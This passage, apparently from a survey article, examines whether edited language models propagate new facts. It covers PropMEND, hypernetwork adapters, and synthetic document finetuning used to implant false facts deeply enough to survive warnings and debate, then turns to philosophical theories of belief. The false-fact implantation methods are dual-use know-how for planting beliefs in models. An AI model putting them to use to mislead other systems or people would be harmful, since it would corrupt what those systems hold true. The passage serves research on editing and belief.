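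On the fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, inserting the new country raised accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 54 per cent on Qwen2.5, between 35 and 45 per cent on Llama-3 and between 45 and 51 per cent on Qwen3. The unedited models had scored 51, 43 and 45 per cent respectively with their original facts. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. So the edited models still had the second fact and could use it about as well as before once they had the right intermediate entity.

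Shi also measured the hidden state at that point in Qwen2.5 and found that finetuning had moved it no closer to the new entity. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the description of the person's country still represented the old one. When Shi added a training term that moved the hidden state towards the new entity, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71 per cent, without any two-hop questions in the training data.

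The crude editor is therefore the best explanation for the extra failures on two-hop questions after an edit. This conclusion depends heavily on one preprint by a single author, and the patching experiment covered only models with seven or eight billion weights. But the studies of layer order, which used different editors and an older model, also support it.

Many failures don't come from the edit, though. Qwen2.5 answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with its original facts and 30 per cent after finetuning. If it had trouble with the same chains both times, about two-thirds of its wrong answers after the edit reflect difficulties it already had. Some of these arise because the model doesn't know the second fact, but Shi found that it also fails to use facts it knows. On chains where Qwen2.5 could recall both facts, it answered 75 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Retraining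 it with the extra term on the first fact, which it already knew, raised this to 89 per cent. Plain finetuning on the same text lowered it to 57 per cent.

Separate storage is still the most plausible explanation for failures on reversed facts, where there is no intermediate entity to insert. One could test this directly by taking a model that had learned both directions from ordinary text, changing the forward fact by several methods, and asking for the reverse. If any method changed the reverse answer without training on text in that order, the two directions would have to share something in the weights. More generally, if SDF or PropMEND can make a consequence follow without training on it, separate storage can't explain why it didn't follow after a ROME edit.

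## Training methods that make the consequences follow

Two kinds of methods come closest to changing a model's answers about the consequences of a new fact. One trains the editor on examples of successful propagation, and the other trains the model on thousands of documents written as if the fact were true. Both do much better than editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit on tests of propagation, but it is hard to tell whether the model inferred the consequences or the training had already supplied them.

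### Training an editor to propagate

MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues trained to convert a finetuning update into a more selective one, is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets or changes the weights of another network. *PropMEND* keeps this design but changes what the training rewards. Each training step works as follows:

1. The researchers take a sentence that states a new fact, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", and compute the gradient that ordinary finetuning on the sentence would use.
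2. The hypernetwork transforms this gradient, and the researchers apply the result to the language model's weights.
3. They ask the edited model questions that depend on the fact, such as the year in which the UK prime minister was born.
4. They adjust the hypernetwork so that its future edits make the right answers more probable.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is

L = c × Lₑ + Lₗₒ꜀, where Lₑ = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

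Here p(aᵢ | qᵢ) is the probability that the edited model gives the right answer aᵢ to the dependent question qᵢ, P is the number of such questions, and c is a weight, typically 0.1. Lₗₒ꜀ penalizes any change in the model's output on an unrelated question. MEND uses the same formula, except that Lₑ covers only a paraphrase of the edited question. After training, the hypernetwork can edit in facts it has never seen, given only the sentence that states the fact.

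The researchers first tested this on RippleEdits, using a Llama model with one billion weights. In 31.9 per cent of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the sentence that states the edit. The question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records is one of these, because its answer is the new sibling named in the edit, Nicholas Carminowe. A model can get such questions right by repeating the new name, so the researchers scored them separately.

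| Method | Dependent question, answer in the new fact | Dependent question, answer elsewhere | Answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Finetuning all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |

The last column covers only dependent questions whose answers don't appear in the new fact. Finetuning scored slightly worse than no edit on these harder questions, though it was excellent at the ones it could answer by copying. PropMEND scored nearly twice as high as MEMIT on the harder questions and matched the score for putting the fact in the prompt.

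A score of 22.4 per cent is still low, but the small model often doesn't know the other fact it needs, such as the names of Starmer's siblings. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, the researchers kept such questions in the test. PropMEND's edits also improved the model's score on unrelated questions, from 27.7 to 35.4 per cent (last column). The hypernetwork had trained on 3,686 other edits from RippleEdits, so it had presumably learned something about answering that benchmark's questions in general. This could also account for part of the gain on dependent questions.

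For a cleaner test, the researchers wrote short stories that link an invented person or company to three real entities of the same type. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and moved to China after retiring. The researchers then asked for facts such as the currency of his birth country. They used 189 real people, countries and other entities that models tend to know about, and 38 relations such as "currency" and "capital". They left some entities and relations out of the hypernetwork's training. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

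| Method | Entities and relations both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

Most of PropMEND's improvement came from rewarding correct answers to dependent questions. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing those questions with paraphrases during training cut accuracy on familiar entities and relations from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent, barely above the unedited model. Moving the edits to the top five layers also lowered accuracy, to 41.2 per cent, which fits the earlier finding that an edit can come too late in the network for the model to use it.

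The scaled-up hypernetwork has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits, and was trained on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. It was nearly perfect on familiar material but no better than the smaller one when both the entity and the relation were new. Putting the story in the prompt still worked for about half of those questions.

This pattern could mean that the hypernetwork does the inference itself. With 189 entities and 38 relations, there are at most about 7,200 facts to learn. The hypernetwork could learn that the United States uses the dollar and write "the currency of Jacobson's birthplace is the dollar" into the model as a separate fact. The edited model would then give the right answer without combining the two facts. But the hypernetwork couldn't have learned the answers for relations missing from its training, so the column for those relations is the best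 evidence that the edited model combined some facts itself. The scaled-up version scored 42.9 per cent on them, compared with 10.5 per cent for the unedited model.

### Joining facts or following cues

Other recent hypernetworks generate a whole LoRA adapter, the set of weights that LoRA adds to a model, rather than transforming a gradient. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained such hypernetworks on 1.25 million questions of one to four hops, built from Wikidata facts. They report that larger hypernetworks generalize more reliably to unseen entities and relations. As the target language model grew, accuracy on held-out subjects, such as philosophy and civil engineering, rose faster with hypernetworks than with LoRA finetuning or full finetuning.

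These results are more encouraging than PropMEND's flat 17.8 per cent, but they are weaker evidence about editing. The facts are real, so the target model may already know some of them, and a larger model probably knows more. Dhankhar and colleagues also distinguish their task, teaching a model a fixed body of facts, from knowledge editing.

A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't always mean that the model combined the facts. Suppose an adapter contains the fact that Anna Dolan works for Perrin Ltd, and the prompt includes the fact that Perrin Ltd is based in Wexcombe. When asked which city Dolan's employer is based in, the model can answer "Wexcombe" without recalling anything about Dolan, because Wexcombe is the only city in the prompt.

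*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark MHRBench to detect this shortcut. The paper tests SHINE, a hypernetwork that reads a text and generates an adapter for Qwen3-8B in a single pass. Each question needs two or three facts, which can come from the original model, the adapter or the prompt. The facts from the original model are drawn from those in *MQUAKE* that Qwen3-8B can recall, and the others use made-up names.

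To rule out the shortcut, they added a second chain with the same relations but different entities. In the example above, they would add that Tom Reed works for Harlow Ltd and that Harlow Ltd is based in Millbury. A model that only looks for a city would now choose Wexcombe and Millbury about equally often, whether the question was about Dolan or Reed. The table shows their two-hop results, with averages over the questions about each chain in the last two columns.

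| First fact from | Second fact from | One chain: correct | Two chains: correct | Two chains: the other chain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% | 4.8% |
| Prompt | Original model | 83.0% | 63.2% | 0.2% |
| Original model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Adapter | Original model | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% | 3.9% |

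The highest score in the one-chain test, 96.4 per cent, came almost entirely from the shortcut. With a second chain present, accuracy fell below 2 per cent, and the model gave the other chain's answer about as often as the right one. By contrast, facts in the prompt combined well with facts from the original model in either order. The model showed some ability to combine the adapter's facts with others only when the prompt supplied the first fact and the adapter supplied the second.

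The adapter's facts also failed at an earlier step. When the adapter supplied the first fact and the original model supplied the second, Qwen3-8B usually stopped at the intermediate entity. With two chains, it named the wrong chain's entity almost as often as the right one, which is like naming Harlow Ltd as Dolan's employer nearly half the time. The adapter seems to have associated the relation with two possible answers without reliably linking each answer to its subject, so part of the failure is poor recall. The test covered only one hypernetwork.

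Zheng and colleagues didn't test PropMEND, but its stories allow a similar, partial check. Each story has three entities of one type, so a model that picked one of Jacobson's three countries at random and recalled its currency would be right about a third of the time. PropMEND's scores of 64.0 and 98.5 per cent are far above that. Its scores of 34.7 per cent for new entities and 33.3 for new relations are close to it, although scaling up raised both to over 42. On unfamiliar material, the edited models may often have connected Jacobson with his countries without tracking which one the question was about.

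### Training on a world where the fact is true

Synthetic document finetuning doesn't need an editor trained in advance. Slocum and colleagues begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the false fact is true, with background, supporting reasoning and possible implications. One purpose is to settle questions that editing the fact alone would leave open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the universe context can specify whether the length of a year would change or some other mechanism would preserve it.

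A language model then lists types of document, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them once. The documents average about 500 tokens, so the 40,000 for each fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5. Slocum and colleagues use LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and the ordinary web pages, one false fact at a time.

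The web pages help stop the model from bringing up the fact where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asks about a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and leave it out of the training loss, which teaches the model to bring up the fact freely only after the marker. These measures reduced unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them.

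Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts that varied in plausibility. The most plausible concern events after the model's training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025. Others contradict the record of recent events or make false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, which they call egregious, contradict basic knowledge by claiming, for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

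They compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they turned every clause of the universe context into a separate one-sentence edit, so the edits covered the background and implications as well as the central claim. This is fairer than comparing SDF with a single edit, but AlphaEdit works best when the subject and object are short and close together, and many of these clauses were hard to fit to that form.

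### The three parts of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by an implanted fact's generality, robustness and internal representation. Their running example is the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the real standard is 350°F.

To test generality, they give the model tasks on which the fact has some bearing but don't mention it:

- Downstream tasks require the model to do some work, such as writing code for a smart oven.
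- Causal implications concern direct consequences of the fact, such as the safety rules that a commercial bakery needs.
- Fermi estimates are rough calculations of a quantity that the fact would change. To estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, for instance, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. SDF and prompting did well on all three tests except with egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

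SDF held up better than prompting in the robustness tests. Slocum and colleagues told one set of models that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, although voters had rejected it. They then warned each model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result, but the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. SDF models also usually kept the implanted fact when they were asked to find errors in a text that stated it and when they debated another model for four rounds.

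Longer reasoning made little difference. In an experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false accounts partway through an answer in at most about 10 per cent of cases. One response about the cake described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may give models little incentive to question what they treat as established facts.

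The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using Llama's hidden states. They counted a fact as successfully implanted if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. SDF passed this test for most facts, but so did prompting, even though prompted models abandoned the implanted facts under pressure.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together, plus 20 true facts it already knew. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate the false facts from all the true ones, then tested them on a subject left out of the training. The probes identified most false facts, but failed on all those about events after the model's cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe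 may be responding to words expressing surprise, which are more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

### Where implanted facts fail

A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness when they showed models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was correct. Neither SDF nor prompting did well on egregious facts in that test.

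Training generally worked better when the false answer was already plausible to the model. The probability that the unedited model gave to that answer in multiple-choice questions explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most tests (r² near 0.6). Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were enough for most facts, while egregious ones benefited from more. For one egregious fact, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000 lowered the share of answers consistent with it from 80 to 50 per cent.

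The credibility of the sources mattered less to the models than it would to a rational agent, even though this dependence on the prior looks Bayesian. Replacing credible people and institutions in the documents with fictional ones, or removing them, made no difference. Even labeling every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false had little effect, except on egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues prevented implantation altogether only by training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the fact was true.

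Evidence supplied after training had a stronger effect. A detailed web search result contradicting the implanted fact substantially reduced the model's commitment to it. An equally detailed result supporting the false fact had a similar effect on the unedited model, so the effect may reflect a general tendency to accept authoritative text in the prompt.

### Did the documents contain the answers?

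Some of the 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F very probably discuss bakery safety or worn-out ovens, just as documents about Sunak's premiership might mention his wife. The universe context even includes implications of the baking fact. A model trained on text stating that hotter ovens need replacing sooner could give the expected answer about maintenance costs by recalling that text.

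One published example shows how this could happen. The false fact is that financial traders unconsciously choose prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context mentions brain scans that support the claim and an invented hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to estimate the annual tuition income of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States.

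The SDF model explained the demand for these programmes by citing the same brain scans and 23 per cent improvement. It estimated their income at $66 million, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models each estimated about $23 million. But much of the difference came from assuming 68 students per programme instead of 20 or 25, which nothing in the universe context supports. Citing the invented research was probably enough for the judge to count the answer as consistent with the false fact. SDF encourages models to bring the fact up, which could therefore raise their generality scores.

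Slocum and colleagues also tested how much document variety mattered. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. More variety barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the generality tests. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. However, more varied documents also cover more of the consequences that might be tested, so a model that only memorized those consequences would show the same improvement.

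Some findings are hard to explain by memorized wording. SDF models trained only on English documents held to the false facts just as strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas Qin and colleagues found that edits made by other methods mostly didn't transfer to other languages. SDF models also used the facts in coding tasks very unlike the training documents. But a model can transfer a memorized consequence to another language or format without having inferred it.

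Removing selected consequences from the training data would be a better test. Researchers could replace any passages about oven wear, equipment costs or maintenance with other material about cakes, then ask the model for the maintenance estimate. They would also need to check that the model knew that heat shortens an oven's life. If the estimate still changed in the right direction, the model would have had to connect the new temperature with that knowledge on its own. The variety experiment doesn't remove consequences in this way.

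### Facts and consequences left out of training

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes closer by testing facts that the model has seen no documents about. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model questions about it. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

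The measure was the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in either the answer or the model's reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, this share rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as ordinary SDF models trained on documents about the fact in question, except when the fact concerned events after the model's cutoff.

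The training documents weren't about these new facts, so memorization of what the documents covered is a much less likely explanation for the increase, although the same generator produced the training facts and the new ones. But when the original model acted on a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from, so its response counted as a failure. Much of the increase may therefore come from the model no longer mentioning its source. The new fact was also in the prompt, where models already use facts well, so the increase doesn't show that a model can work out the consequences of a fact stored in its weights.

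The researchers also added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised scores further on several tests, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of success, so they acknowledge that a high score after this training may not mean the model holds the fact more deeply. This problem doesn't affect the rise from 0.09 to 0.86, which came before the reinforcement learning. The models remained less resistant to challenge than ordinary SDF models.

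Another approach is to train the model explicitly on a fact's consequences. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues proposed deductive closure training, in which a model generates statements that follow from a text and then trains on those it judges to be correct. For the Sunak edit, the model could infer that the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty and then learn this as a separate fact. *PropMEND* groups the method with others that train on examples of propagation, and notes that they need a lot of extra data for each new fact.

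Deductive closure training can still be a valid way to update a model if the model memorizes the consequences, because the model worked them out before learning them. But a correct answer about Murty would then show only that the model remembered its earlier conclusion. To test whether the model can use the new fact in further inference, a tester would have to ask about consequences the model had not generated.

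Shi's extra training term improved answers to two-hop questions left out of training. This is stronger evidence than the SDF results that a model can infer a consequence from a fact in its weights, but it covers only consequences one step away. For more distant consequences, such as the effect of oven temperature on a bakery's maintenance budget, it remains plausible that the model memorized the answer from its training documents instead of inferring it.

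## Does a fact without its implications count as a belief?

Suppose an edit changes what a model recalls and little else, so that it names Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister but still names Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. Whether the model believes that Sunak is prime minister depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers hold that a belief must be able to combine with others to produce new ones. Others point out that people often fail to combine their beliefs but are still considered to have them.

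### States cut off from inference

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gives the most direct argument that isolation rules out belief. A subdoxastic state is a psychological state that helps cause beliefs but isn't itself a belief. For example, English speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, so their minds presumably store information about the rules of English, but most can't state those rules.

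Stich finds two differences between such states and beliefs. People can normally report what they believe when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain grammatical rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If her mind merely stores the rule for use in understanding speech, she won't. Stich's argument from isolation is roughly:

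1. Given suitable other beliefs, a belief can serve as a premise for a very wide range of conclusions.
2. Some states carry the same information as a belief but can lead only to a narrow range of conclusions.
3. Those states are therefore not beliefs, even though they affect what a person thinks and does.

The edited model can report the new fact about Sunak but does badly at drawing inferences from it. Stored grammar is almost the opposite, because it shapes everything a person says but the person can't report it. The closest of Stich's cases is an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, in which men preferred one of two nearly identical photographs of a girl without noticing that her pupils were larger in it. Some of them might have noticed if asked about the pupils. Stich still hesitates to say that they believed it all along, because the information was isolated. A man who also believed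 that the earlobes were larger in that photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several of the girl's features were larger in it.

Stich's test concerns the inferences a state could take part in, and he accepts that nobody draws every possible inference. GPT-J edited with ROME answered almost none of *MQUAKE*'s multi-hop questions about real changes when it had to answer directly, and only somewhat more when it wrote out its reasoning. The new facts were therefore almost completely isolated.

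A few correct answers don't establish belief either. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that states used in inference, including the stimulation of the retina, count as beliefs. Stich replied that subdoxastic states can also take part in some inferences, so whether a state is a belief depends on the range of inferences it can take part in. But ordinary beliefs also vary in this range. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects that the states people express in words and the ones that show only in their behaviour both meet the test imperfectly, so the test can't identify either kind as the real beliefs.

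### Using a name and thinking about its bearer

Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) applies to thoughts of every kind. Its premise is that a thought has parts the thinker can use in other thoughts. Anyone who can think that Sunak is prime minister must also be able to think that someone else is prime minister and, if they have the concept of being tall, that Sunak is tall.

The constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, and entertaining a thought doesn't require believing it. So a model that names Carrie Johnson doesn't violate the constraint as long as it can also represent the possibility that the prime minister is married to Akshata Murty. If the model answers questions correctly when its prompt states that the two are married, it can presumably represent that possibility.

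The Generality Constraint can be read as more or less demanding. In *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, Clapp and Duhau (2011) say that a precise version has to specify what kind of ability the thinker needs, what entertaining a thought involves, and how many recombinations the thinker must manage. Evans conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one.

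The constraint is more useful for asking whether an edit produced a thought about Sunak at all. That is doubtful if the edit works in only one direction, as ROME's do. *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025) examines a related apparent tension in Evans's work. Evans thought it was easy to acquire a name and use it to refer to someone, but intellectually demanding to acquire the "adequate Idea" needed to think about that person.

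A model might likewise learn to output "Rishi Sunak" in one more context without connecting it to what it knows about him. Shi similarly found that finetuning taught Qwen2.5 to name a person's new country while its hidden state still represented the old one. Such a model may not have formed a belief about the new country, in which case it hasn't failed to draw a conclusion from one.

### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

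In 1970, W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described a person's beliefs as a web. As Hase and colleagues summarize the idea, core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, but any belief may eventually be overturned. The idea assumes that evidence bears on many beliefs together, so a surprising observation leaves a choice about which to give up. Accepting Sunak as prime minister gives a reason to reconsider every belief that depended on Johnson's being in office. But the web describes how beliefs should respond to one another, so a model that accepts the new fact and leaves those beliefs unchanged may have revised its beliefs badly.

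Donald Davidson made a stronger claim, that a subject must be largely coherent to have any beliefs. His argument starts with an interpreter who has to work out what someone believes from their words and actions. To begin, the interpreter must assume that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thought that norms of rationality constrain how anyone attributes beliefs, and that this constraint is essential to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, on his view, isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere with one another would not really be beliefs.

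One wrong answer about Carrie Johnson wouldn't trouble Davidson's interpreter much if the model's other answers about Britain made sense. But suppose the edited model also answers that the prime minister used to be mayor of London, once edited *The Spectator* and won the 2019 general election, all of which is true of Boris Johnson. The interpreter would make better sense of the model by concluding that it believes Johnson is prime minister but oddly answers one question with Sunak's name. For a holist, the number of related answers that have changed matters more than any single answer.

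### People also miss consequences

If missing a consequence of a fact showed that someone didn't believe the fact, people would have very few beliefs. Many formal theories ignore such failures and treat an agent as believing everything that follows from its beliefs, which creates the problem of logical omniscience. One such theory represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which everything the person believes is true. If Sunak is prime minister and is married to Murty in all of those worlds, then the prime minister is married to Murty in all of them too. The theory therefore cannot describe someone who believes the first two facts but not the third.

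In the 1980s, Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement called minimal rationality. An agent with beliefs must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would obviously be useful to it. If it made none, attributing beliefs to it wouldn't help anyone predict what it would do. In one of his examples, a man knows that flames ignite petrol and that he is holding a lit match, but he uses the match to look inside a petrol tank. He has failed to combine the two beliefs, but it is still natural to say that he holds both.

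Unedited GPT-J missed more than half of the multi-hop questions in *MQUAKE*, so a standard for belief that required answering most of them would mean that it didn't believe the facts it learned in ordinary training either. An edited model that answers a few of these questions might meet a very low standard.

In 1982, David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions, and that he never used all three beliefs at once. The street and the railway both ran east–west in one fragment and north–south in the other.

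Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to address logical omniscience. If a person has several belief states, they can hold one belief in one state and a second in another without believing what follows from the two together. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe what a person knows by specifying which information is available for which purposes. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately answer yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one.

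In the same way, the information that Sunak is prime minister could be available to an edited model when it names the prime minister but not when it names the prime minister's wife. But this description may only restate which question the model answered correctly. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments does not make theories of belief more accurate descriptions or better explanations.

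Lewis's example suggests how to make the claim more specific. Each of his fragments had consequences of its own, so when he thought of the street as running east–west, he would have expected the railway to do the same. An edited model would be fragmented in this sense if its answers consistently fit Sunak in some contexts and Johnson in others. The model Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law comes fairly close, since it relied on the law in physics problems but not when criticizing a text. Implanted beliefs about gravity even affected models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. GPT-J edited with ROME doesn't fit this description, because its new facts had hardly any consequences in any context.

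Some cases may have no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely affirm that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He calls this "in-between" believing, because it isn't quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. A model that reliably names Sunak as prime minister but writes Carrie Johnson's name on the prime minister's invitations could be a similar case.

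### Repairing a mismatch

Once Lewis noticed the conflict, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. Someone who named Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife would usually correct the answer just as quickly if a friend reminded them that Sunak was now in office. People's readiness to correct themselves is a large part of why missing a consequence counts so little against their having the belief. It is unclear whether edited models also correct themselves when reminded.

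The nearest evidence comes from robustness tests by Slocum and colleagues. When models edited by prompting or with AlphaEdit were warned about false training, they often went back to the original fact. This can make a model's answers consistent again, but only by abandoning the new fact. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the new fact, and often answered another model's objections with supporting details from the implanted account.

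However, these tests didn't ask a model to reconcile two of its own answers, and the warning also identified the new information as the problem. A more neutral test would show the model that it had named Sunak as prime minister and Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, then ask whether the two answers fit together. If it changed the wife to Murty, it would be making the same correction a person would. If it changed the prime minister back to Johnson, the old fact would evidently have more influence on it than the new one. The tester would also have to ask about pairs of answers that do fit, in case the model changes an answer whenever someone questions it.

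Even a successful repair would normally last only for that conversation because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, standard models keep no memory from one conversation to the next. The next user could get the same wrong answer. This alone is weak evidence against belief, since a person with severe amnesia might have to work out the same conclusion every morning and would still have beliefs. A model that couldn't make the repair even when shown both answers would be much less like a person who had overlooked something.

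### Agent, simulator or database

All of this assumes that a language model could have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues compare three ways of thinking about a model. In one, the model is like an agent with a single set of beliefs, which would make its answers about Sunak and Carrie Johnson inconsistent.

If a language model is like a simulator of agents, it predicts what different authors would write, and only the author it is currently imitating has beliefs. One question may lead it to imitate someone writing in 2023, and another someone writing in 2021. Each answer would then fit the beliefs of its author. Editing the model is ambiguous because the edit doesn't specify whose beliefs should change.

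If the model is like a database, it stores information for people to use but does not itself aim to keep that information consistent. The developers are then responsible for the conflicting entries.

The way models are trained partly supports more than one of these views. A model first learns to predict text by many authors who disagree. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly, which rewards truth and consistency to some extent. Hase and colleagues say it is unknown how far this later training gives a model beliefs of its own.

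They conclude that when an edit fails to carry over, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or its tendency to reproduce its training text. We therefore can't tell from a wrong answer about the prime minister's wife which kind of system the model is. Shi's patching experiment traced many failures to the edit, but it doesn't settle this either, because a simulator or a well-organized database could also look up the right second fact once it had the right intermediate entity.

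It would be more informative to vary the context of the question. A tester could ask for the names of the prime minister and the prime minister's wife as a 2021 newspaper would give them, then as a 2023 newspaper would, and then with no source specified. If the two answers matched each other for each date, that would show the model can keep the two periods apart. If they conflicted only when no source was specified, that would support the simulator view. If they conflicted even with a date, imitation of different authors would be a much less likely explanation.

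### Published standards for belief in models

The least demanding standard depends only on direct answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a criterion from later work by Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms that claim, or a similar one, when asked directly. An edited model that reliably names Sunak would meet this standard whatever it answers about his wife. The paper measures logical coherence as a separate trait, so under this approach a model can have incoherent beliefs.

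Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add a condition in *Are language models rational?*, arguing that a state can be a belief only if its standard of correctness is truth. A belief that one is a head chef is defective if it's false, while imagining that one is a head chef isn't. On their view, the states of a model trained purely to predict text are correct if they help it predict text, so they aren't beliefs even if they include an accurate picture of the world. Norms of rationality don't apply to such a model, which makes it arational, like a toaster. Later training that rewards truthfulness can make truth part of the states' standard of correctness, and so turn them into beliefs.

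Many propagation tests used GPT-J, which had no such later training. On this account, it had no beliefs before or after the edit, so its inconsistent answers are not irrational. The chat version of Llama 3.3 that Slocum and colleagues used is a better candidate for having beliefs. An edit to that model is still not a rational change of mind, since it comes from outside, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that the resulting beliefs ought to be coherent however the model acquired them.

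They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in a claim, p. A tester asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree, as(p), and all the ways it might disagree, ds(p). The model's credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

For example, if an edited model would agree that Sunak is prime minister with probability 0.72, disagree with probability 0.08 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Editors usually change the probability that the model completes a sentence with Sunak's name, which can differ from its credence. The edited model in Hase and colleagues' artificial world could complete a sentence with the new object without labelling the sentence true. By this measure, then, an edit might not produce a belief in the edited fact. The measure relies only on a model's answers, so it wouldn't work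 for a model that lies.

Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from accuracy to explain why these credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that Sunak is prime minister and 0.6 that he isn't. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The model scores 0.40 if Sunak is prime minister and 0.80 if he isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts are.

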